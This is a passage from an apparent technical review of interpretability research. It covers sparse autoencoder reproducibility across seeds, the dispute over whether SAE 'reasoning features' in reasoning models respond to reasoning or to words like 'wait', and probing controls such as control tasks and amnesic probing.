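Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions are random and frozen in two other image networks, SigLIP and DINOv2. At layer 11 of SigLIP and layer 6 of DINOv2, the learned directions reconstructed activations more accurately and with fewer active latents. In SigLIP, ordinary SAEs left 10% of the variance unexplained with 223 active latents, while SAEs with random directions left 14% unexplained with 929. In DINOv2, ordinary SAEs left 10.5% unexplained with 552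 active latents, while SAEs with random directions left 18.5% unexplained with 1,177.

### Training again from another seed

A latent might also be an accident of one training run. If it represents something in the network, an SAE that starts from different random weights should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the latents recurred when the starting weights changed.

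To compare two SAEs, researchers pair each latent in one with exactly one latent in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They can do this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, count a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

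They varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, the shares were these:

| Design | Tokens | Both methods chose the same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
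| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

By 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction and several other scores were already close to those of the reference SAE, although most latents did not meet the criterion. Auto-interpretability was sometimes higher with less data. These scores therefore cannot be used to tell whether individual latents would reappear after retraining.

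Agreement on a latent's partner is a much weaker result than finding the same latent in both SAEs. In one pair with moderate cosine similarities, the latent from the 5-million-token SAE responded to medical words, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high cosine similarities, both latents responded to comparatives followed by words such as "than".

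True reproducibility under a new seed may be lower than the table suggests, because the two SAEs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely with thousands of latents and different starting weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions can stay close to their starting values while reconstruction improves. In one run, most had moved little after 5% of training, when the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Two SAEs with the same starting weights could therefore agree partly because their decoder directions have not moved far.

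A latent that fails to recur across seeds is not necessarily pure noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unstable latents lie in small subspaces that do recur. An SAE can describe the same plane with many different pairs of directions, and the seed may decide which pair it learns. If so, the plane would be a property of the network's activations, but the particular pair of directions would not.

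### Comparing what the latents do

All these comparisons look at directions. Two latents with the same decoder direction can still fire on different inputs, and then ablating them has different effects. Li therefore ablated a latent in one SAE and, separately, its partner in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the image network's output. If **δ** is the change from the first ablation and **δ**′ the change from the second, the error is

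$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

with both sums taken over the same held-out images. Li counts the ablation as carried across seeds if the error is at most 0.25. A second change with the same direction as the first but half its size would just pass.

Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three combinations of network, layer and SAE size. The ablation's effect held across training runs for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the combination. Many latents therefore have an effect that does not depend on one training run, but a researcher cannot assume this of any particular latent.

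None of the ablations transferred to the second SAE when it had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the partners among the trained latents, so the criterion is hard to meet by chance. But these controls are weak baselines, because removing an unrelated direction would rarely have nearly the same effect.

Running the rest of the network for every ablation is expensive, so Li also looked for a way to predict the result from the edited layer alone. The predicted error is

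$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ measures how similar the latents' activations are across the images, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the directions are identical (*c* = 1) and the strengths are equal (*r* = 1), the prediction is a pass only when ρ is at least 0.875. With ρ = 0.8, for example, the predicted error is 0.4.

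This rule was wrong for at most 1.3% of the pairs in any combination, compared with 3.4% for a rule based only on the encoder and decoder directions. Li added the more accurate rule after seeing the main results, but it also made fewer errors on a second sample of latents from the same SAEs. At least one of the more accurate rule's errors persisted on a separate set of images, so checking the network's output can still reveal differences that don't appear in the layer's activations.

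An effect that replicates across SAEs trained with different seeds is better evidence for a latent than a high auto-interpretability score from one SAE. It still doesn't establish what the latent means, because SAEs trained on the same activations can agree on a pattern that comes from the data. One could test for this by training several SAEs on the activations of a random network. If their latents recurred across seeds about as often as the trained network's, the agreement would reflect structure in the inputs rather than anything the network had learned.

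## "Reasoning" features that respond to words such as "wait"

Heap and colleagues found that latents in random networks mostly respond to single tokens. Latents in trained networks can do the same, even when researchers describe them much more abstractly. A recent dispute concerns "reasoning features", latents said to represent how a language model works through a problem. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and these often include remarks like "Wait, let me check that". A latent that fires on such a remark might be responding to the checking or only to the word "wait".

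### The claim

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model. They used equal amounts of chat text and reasoning traces.

To find the latents involved in reasoning, the researchers first looked for words that are much more common in the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, than in reference solutions to the same problems. After removing words common in books, they chose ten that signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration. AIRI, the researchers' institute in Moscow, gives "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples.

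They then scored each latent *i* by how far its activation concentrates around these words:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

Here μᵢⁿᵉᵃʳ is the latent's mean activation from two tokens before a listed word to three tokens after it, and μᵢᶠᵃʳ is its mean activation everywhere else. Each fraction is the latent's share of the total activation of all latents. The entropy factor *H*ᵢ is 0 if the latent fires near only one of the ten words and 1 if it fires equally near all ten. If a latent fires equally near two of the words, its first term falls to about 43% of its full value.

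Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring latents by hand and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with each one by adding its decoder direction at twice the latent's maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 9 latents raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points.

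They took the best nine, and one that shortened the traces, to two more benchmarks: AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems in mathematics, and GPQA Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered each question four times, and its most common answer counted. These are the results for four of the latents:

| Latent steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average tokens per MATH-500 trace |
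|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |

The paper gives figures for steering with seven latents, six of which improved the model's scores on all three benchmarks. Galichin and colleagues conclude that specific, interpretable parts of the model are causally linked to its reasoning.

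This evidence goes further than the evidence for most claimed features because it includes an effect on the model's performance. But the effect is less certain than it looks in the table. The largest gain on AIME, 13.4 points, is four problems out of 30. The researchers chose nine of the latents for their accuracy on MATH-500, so chance alone would make those latents look good there. Every comparison also uses the same unsteered result, and all seven latents beat it on AIME, including 3942, which did worse on the other two benchmarks. A baseline score that was low by chance would produce that pattern. The paper also reports no comparison with random directions.

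Longer reasoning traces also did not always come with better performance. The abstract reports 2.2% higher performance and 20.5% longer traces, but these figures come from different latents (4395 and 16778, respectively). The latent with the largest gain on AIME shortened the traces on all three benchmarks.

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the 46 latents exist before a model learns to reason. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and then continued its training with the reasoning model, with reasoning traces, or with both. They counted a latent as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent of the new SAE. None of the 46 were present at the start or after switching only to the reasoning model, and 4% were present after switching only to reasoning traces. After both changes, 60% or 51% were present, depending on which change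 came first.

A latent that only detects "wait" could show the same pattern, because representing that word becomes more useful once a model is trained to write "Wait, let me check". The 46 latents also came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model and partly on reasoning traces, so many of that SAE's other latents might also appear only at the last stage. Measuring the same percentages for randomly chosen latents would show whether the result has anything to do with reasoning.

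### Candidates from a contrast between texts

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such latents respond to reasoning or to the language that usually comes with it. Ma had earlier worked on the study of overly broad explanations. The new team set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It fires reliably on reasoning in many domains and much less on other text.
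- It does not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing its logic.

They took reasoning text from two datasets: s1K, which has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked traces, and General Inquiry, which has question-and-answer pairs from many domains. Ordinary text came from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and gave each text a score for each latent, equal to the latent's highest activation on any token. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average scores in units of their standard deviation:

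$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The 100 top-ranked latents became the candidates. Ma and colleagues repeated this for 22 configurations. The 14 main ones pair each of the two datasets with three layers of Gemma 3 12B, three layers of Gemma 3 4B and one layer of the DeepSeek model. The other eight cover three more models and two other ways of ranking latents.

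For the DeepSeek model, they used Galichin and colleagues' SAE but chose their own 100 latents from it instead of testing the published 46. Their selection may also favour a different kind of latent, because an appendix describes the texts as truncated to 64 tokens. That would leave only the opening of each trace, and doubts and corrections usually come later. Many of the candidates responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

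The candidates were not very selective. In the main configurations, their average *d* was between 0.68 and 1.04. In an extra run on Gemma 3 4B, the average candidate scored a reasoning text higher than an ordinary one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The candidates also varied with the dataset. Across the six combinations of Gemma 3 model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates found with s1K were also among the 100 found with General Inquiry. A latent that represented reasoning in general should usually appear in both lists, so this small overlap is evidence against most of the candidates even before further tests.

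### Injecting words into ordinary text

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or used them to replace other words. They also inserted short sequences, for a total of eight strategies. For each strategy, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and computed Cohen's *d* again. The strategy with the largest effect decided the latent's class:

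| Class | Effect of injection | Average share of candidates, 14 main configurations | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | *d* of at least 0.8 | 44% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | *d* from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | *d* from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | *d* below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

The paper's main result is that 45% to 90% of candidates responded to the injected tokens, depending on the configuration. These percentages count candidates in any of the first three classes, so they include small effects. The range is for the 14 main configurations, and including the other eight widens it to 43% to 96%. In the first preprint, from January 2026, it was 59% to 94% over 20 configurations. For Galichin and colleagues' SAE, 77% of the candidates from s1K and 59% of those from General Inquiry responded. The effect was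 large for 46% of the s1K candidates and 25% of the General Inquiry candidates.

This test is easy to trigger because it uses the highest activation, so an inserted word has to excite the latent only once in 64 tokens. Suppose a latent's score averages 1 on ordinary text, 5 when someone inserts "wait", and 20 when a trace actually revises an earlier step. If the standard deviation is 2, injection gives *d* = (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and the latent counts as token-driven even though it responds four times as strongly to a revision as to the word alone. The test shows that certain words are enough to raise the activation, but not that the latent responds only to those words.

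Some of Ma and colleagues' other figures suggest that this matters. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, injection raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, almost to the 558 they reached on reasoning text. But their median activation rose only from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 they reached on reasoning text.

The researchers also measured how much of each latent's activation on natural text falls on its 30 strongest tokens. For the same model and layer, activation was always more concentrated in the candidates from General Inquiry than in those from s1K. But General Inquiry had fewer token-driven latents in six of the seven comparisons, when it should have had more if injection measured dependence on a few words.

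There is also no null baseline. All eight strategies insert tokens chosen because they activate the latent. Inserting unrelated words in the same places would show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the text, and this control matters most for the weakest class.

The injection results are still a serious problem for how researchers select candidates. Ma and colleagues also used the highest activation to select candidates, so a latent could become one because of a single typical word per text, and the injection results show that such a word is enough for many candidates.

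### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Some latents respond to a style or sentence pattern that three inserted tokens cannot reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a second test on up to 20 of the context-dependent candidates in each configuration. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to try to refute the claim that these latents represent reasoning.

Gemini received a latent's strongest tokens and some texts that activate it, and proposed a pattern that the latent might be detecting. It then wrote five texts that had this pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the content of strongly activating traces but changed the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the latent to at least half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini repeated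 this for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the other configurations produced none either. Gemini classified 236 of the 248 with high confidence as responding to something other than reasoning.

In Gemma 3 4B, latent 163 fired on traces about what to do first and what must follow. It also fired on directions for tourists crossing a jungle to reach a temple, which had the same sequence of "to", "first" and "need to". Latent 1123 fired on a trace calculating how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7, but not on a paraphrase that kept the subtraction and dropped phrases like "I need to".

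The sticker example is convincing because the arithmetic is the same in both versions. Other examples are harder to judge. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, but one of their texts "without reasoning" looks like a plan for packing china so that it won't break, by wrapping the plates separately and then cushioning the cups. One of the paraphrases lists uses of machine learning in healthcare and reads like an encyclopedia entry, so the rewriting may have removed the reasoning along with the style. In the published procedure, the language model that writes the texts also gives the verdict, but people who haven't seen the activations could check whether each text contains reasoning.

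The standard is also very strict. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three. A latent with a recall of 90% would miss about five of 50 paraphrases, and Tian and colleagues measured average recalls of 85% to 94%. Many latents for uncontroversial concepts might therefore fail the false-negative half of this test. Running the procedure on latents for concepts such as French text or the names of cities would show how often a good feature passes. Without that comparison, the result of zero out of 248 shows that the candidates are imperfect, but not how much worse they are than accepted features.

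Reporting firing rates would also help. The procedure treats a latent that fires on 2% of texts about packing and travel the same as one that fires on all of them, although the two are very different.

### The steering study

Ma and colleagues ran a small steering experiment on layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, using the top three candidate features from s1K and the same steering strength as Galichin and colleagues. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA Diamond, it was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with them.

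The abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* calls these changes minimal, which is wrong for two of the three latents. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that the steering damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer. Steering too far along a direction could do this damage whether or not the direction carries reasoning.

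These results do not contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues found, because the two studies used different models, latents and methods of choosing latents. Ma and colleagues treat the experiment as supplementary and argue that benchmark accuracy is a poor test of what a latent represents.

### Why a sparse code might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn the cue instead of the reasoning. They model an activation during reasoning as

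$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction **v**₁ represents a fixed cue of strength *a*, such as the word "wait". The vector **g** represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over *m* other directions, all at right angles to one another and to **v**₁. The dictionary already contains all these directions, so the only open question is which ones a sparse code will use.

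Let *x* be the activation's component along one direction, and *z* the value that the code gives it. Because the directions are perpendicular, the SAE's loss splits into a separate cost for each:

$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda |z|$$

The best choice is to move *x* towards zero by λ/2, or to set *z* to zero if *x* is smaller than that. The cue pays this price once. The rest of the signal pays it in every direction, and each component has a typical size of only *b*/√*m*. As *m* grows, more of the components fall below the threshold and disappear. The theorem puts a limit on the share of the varying signal's squared length that survives on average:

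$$\text{share} \le \frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With *b* = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, which gives these values:

| | 16 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | 1 | 2.5 |
| Typical size of a component | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Components set to zero | 68% | 99% |
| Upper bound on the surviving share | 48% | 1.4% |
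| Exact surviving share | 15% | 0.24% |

The last row uses an exact formula from the proof. A cue of strength 1, as strong as the whole varying signal, would shrink to 0.75 in both cases and keep 56% of its squared length. A code can thus keep most of the cue and lose nearly all of the rest. This mechanism differs from feature absorption.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for top-*k* SAEs. If the number of active latents stays fixed while *m* grows, the surviving share goes to zero.

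The model leaves out much of what makes real SAEs difficult. Its directions are all perpendicular, so there is no superposition. Its codes are optimal and can be negative, while a real SAE computes non-negative activations with a trained encoder. The most important assumption is that reasoning spreads evenly over all *m* directions at every moment. If each step of reasoning instead used just one of the 100 directions, at strength 1, that component would shrink to 0.75, as the cue does, and the code would keep it. The penalty suppresses signals made of many small components at once, and a signal can have many dimensions without using them all at the same time. Nobody has shown which description fits reasoning in a language model, so the theorem explains how the failure could happen but is not evidence that it does.

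### Words that are part of the reasoning

The second criterion treats a response to "wait" as spurious, but each word a language model writes becomes part of its input and can change what it does next. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) replaced the marker that ends a trace with "wait", which substantially improved accuracy on competition mathematics. For Ma and colleagues, this shows that a simple word can raise scores without any deeper mechanism, so better scores after steering are weak evidence of one. But the experiment also shows that the word is useful. A latent that makes the model write "wait" at the right moment could be part of how the model corrects itself, even if it represents nothing about the mathematics.

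Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied what happens inside a model just before it writes "wait". They used crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn one dictionary for several sets of activations, here from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They found a small set of latents that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Steering with many of these changed the reasoning that followed, and the model might start again, recall something it had learned, express doubt or double-check a result. In an example from their poster, steering one latent upwards led the model to conclude that it had found the only solution to a problem about primes. Steering it downwards made the model write "Wait a second, hold on" and look for another solution.

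A latent that activates before "wait" appears cannot simply be detecting that word, though it may respond to other cues in the preceding text. A simpler explanation of the steering results is that the latent might only make "wait" more likely, after which the model continues as it always does after that word. Ma and colleagues raise this possibility for steering in general. One could test it by forcing the model to write the same "wait" with and without steering. If the continuations still differed, the latent would affect more than the choice of word.

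To test whether a latent responds only to the word "wait", researchers could keep the word and change its role. They would compare the latent's activation on "wait" before a real correction, in a story about a bus stop, and in a reasoning trace where nothing needs correcting. If the latent fired equally in all three, it would be a word detector.

### Whether several latents could do it together

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents. They acknowledge that a latent could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and that many latents together could carry information that no single latent does.

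Chen, Plaat and van Stein changed several latents at once in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*. They gave school-level mathematics problems to two Pythia models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. When they copied a small set of latent activations from a run with the prompt into a run without it, the log-probability of the answer rose in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but there was no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter model. This suggests that the set carries something useful in the larger model, but latents for typical reasoning words might have the same effect. A control experiment could test this by copying activations from a run that contains the same words in a nonsensical order.

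If Ma and colleagues' theorem describes real models, larger sets of latents may not help, because the part of the signal that the penalty suppresses is missing from all the latents and ends up in the reconstruction error. Galichin and colleagues' SAE leaves about 16% of the variance in the activations unexplained, which could contain a good deal of information. One could train a probe to predict whether the next step of a trace will correct an earlier one, using traces matched for words like "wait". If the probe worked on the full activations and on the reconstruction error but not on the latents, the SAE would have discarded the relevant signal. If it worked on the latents taken together but not on any one of them, the mistake would have been to search for a single reasoning feature.

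## Probes that find information the network does not use

A probe could help show whether an SAE discards information about reasoning, but probes can mislead too. A probe may be accurate because of what it memorised in training rather than because the activations represent the property. Even if they do represent it, later layers may not use it. Researchers developed controls for both problems around 2020, on language models that are long out of date, and others have since adapted the controls to newer models.

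### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on part-of-speech tagging. The probe reads the activation vector for one word and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so the probe could do well by identifying the word and giving the tag it learned for that word in training, without reading any grammar from the activation.

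To measure how well a probe can memorise words, Hewitt and Liang built a control task:

1. Give each distinct word a random tag, with each tag about as common as in real text. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb wherever it appears.
2. Train a probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict the random tags.
3. Test both probes on new sentences and subtract:

$$\text{probe selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

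Hewitt and Liang call this difference just "selectivity", but it describes a probe, not how strongly a unit prefers one concept. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
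| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but it memorised far more random ones, so its small advantage may come from its own capacity. It also often mistook "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of a plural and of a proper name, which the linear probe was less able to do.

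Probe selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe for parts of speech was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. When probes were trained on random tags instead, accuracy was about 65% on the second layer and 76% on the untrained network. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the part-of-speech probe probably relied less on memorised words there, and the 0.3-point gap may understate what the layer learned about parts of speech. This evidence is indirect because the control measures what a probe can memorise, not what the probe trained on real tags did memorise.

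### How powerful should a probe be?

Choosing probes by probe selectivity favours simple ones, which may miss information stored in a more complicated form. When Hewitt and Liang probed for the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer was 92.3% accurate and a simpler one 89.0%. The larger probe scored slightly higher on the control task than on the real task, so its probe selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer it, because the simpler probe may not be able to read some of the syntax.

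A more basic objection, from information theory, is that activations cannot contain more information about a property than the input does, because the network computes them from the input. *Excess Separability* (2026) credits Pimentel and colleagues, and Voita and Titov, with the point that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property computable from the input. It is then more useful to ask how easily a property can be extracted from the activations than whether they contain it.

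Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Sending random tags for 10,000 words, with 45 equally likely tags, takes 10,000 × log₂ 45, or about 55,000 bits, whichever probe is used. Real tags follow patterns, so the message can be much shorter if the activations make those patterns easy to read. Voita and Titov argue that their measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't require careful tuning of the probe.

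Another objection is that control tasks do not measure the probe alone. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually contain information about which word they belong to, so a high control score partly reflects the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. Its method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, that would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy can be attributed to the probe alone.

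This objection is sound, and it also limits what we can conclude from a good result. A probe that cannot memorise words may still rely on something that merely correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they take high probe selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

A more direct way to rule out memorisation is to test the probe only on words absent from its training data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which studies Pythia models, notes that a control probe can score well by memorising words shared by the training and test data. It takes a similar approach in some of its tasks, allowing no overlap between the two.

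### Control tasks for newer models

In newer work, a probe's easiest shortcut is often something other than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To test for this, one control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real outcomes among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real outcomes than on the shuffled ones, so they used information beyond position. The average difference was 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

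A weaker control shuffles the labels of individual examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used probes to sort activations into three classes according to the evidence a model had been given. For Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy was 91% with real labels and 33% with shuffled ones, and the paper concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels. But shuffling leaves no pattern that carries over to new examples, so even a probe that can memorise a huge number of examples should score about 33%. This control can expose a leak between training and test data, but not a probe's use of shortcuts like word identity or position.

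### Properties the training task did not need

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a property is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks represent properties they have no use for. The networks had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Some learned only from pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others learned from equally many ordinary pairs.

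Ravichander and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish past from present tense in a separate set of sentences. They repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. These are the probe accuracies for one design, an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word:

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Word vectors learned from scratch, property varied | Word vectors learned from scratch, property constant |
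|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probe's accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property had varied during the network's training. Memorised words cannot explain the results, because the probe's training and test data shared none of the words that carry the answer.

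Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points without them. The LSTM may not have learned the rest during training either. Heap and colleagues found that random networks preserve a good deal of structure in text, so comparing the trained LSTM with an untrained one would show how much the training added.

The properties meant to be constant also varied somewhat. Ravichander and colleagues labeled them with an automatic parser, whose tense labels matched those in the probing dataset only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. A network had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and a random half of the strings contained a *c* later on. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, which the network solved perfectly, but a classifier trained on the network's activations detected whether a string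 contained a *c* with 90% accuracy. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

### Removing a property

To test whether a network uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They used a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. Its weights form a matrix **W**, with one row per class.
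2. Remove everything that this classifier reads from each activation **x**:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}^{+}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}$$

3. Train a new classifier on the changed activations and repeat, until the classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common class.

Here **W**⁺ is the pseudoinverse of **W**, and **W**⁺**W** projects **x** onto the space spanned by the rows of **W**. Since **Wx**′ = 0, the old classifier now gives the same output for every input. If **W** has a single row of length one, the formula is the same as for ablating one direction.

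The procedure has to repeat because a network can store a property more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the activation is (*y*, *y*), where *y* is the property, and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can still read *y* from the second coordinate.

As a null baseline, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. At BERT's final layer, the results were as follows:

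| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
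| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy before any information was removed. Probes could identify the starts and ends of phrases well, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT does not use it at this point.

That conclusion applies to one layer and one kind of input. In the test above, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When a mask hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than the drop from random removal. With the mask, removal also had more effect in the middle layers, so BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier and use them little at the end.

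### Damage to other information

INLP removes whatever helps a linear classifier predict the property, including anything merely correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which is related to its grammatical role. After they removed coarse parts of speech in the masked test, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final", which suggests that it had lost information about part of speech. But English has few conjunctions, so removing the directions for that class may also remove much of what identifies the individual words.

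Elazar and colleagues checked for such damage by giving the correct labels back as extra input and retraining the word-prediction layer. In the unmasked test, accuracy rose to 97% for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for dependencies, so removing dependency information had destroyed other information too. Even full recovery would not prove that nothing else was lost, because the retrained layer can use the labels to make up for other losses.

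*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment and compared INLP with methods that change the representations less. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, the one from the average activation of the other classes to the average activation of that class.

| Method | Property | Directions | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
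|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Dependency | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| INLP | Part of speech, fine-grained | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| INLP | Part of speech, coarse | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | Dependency | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
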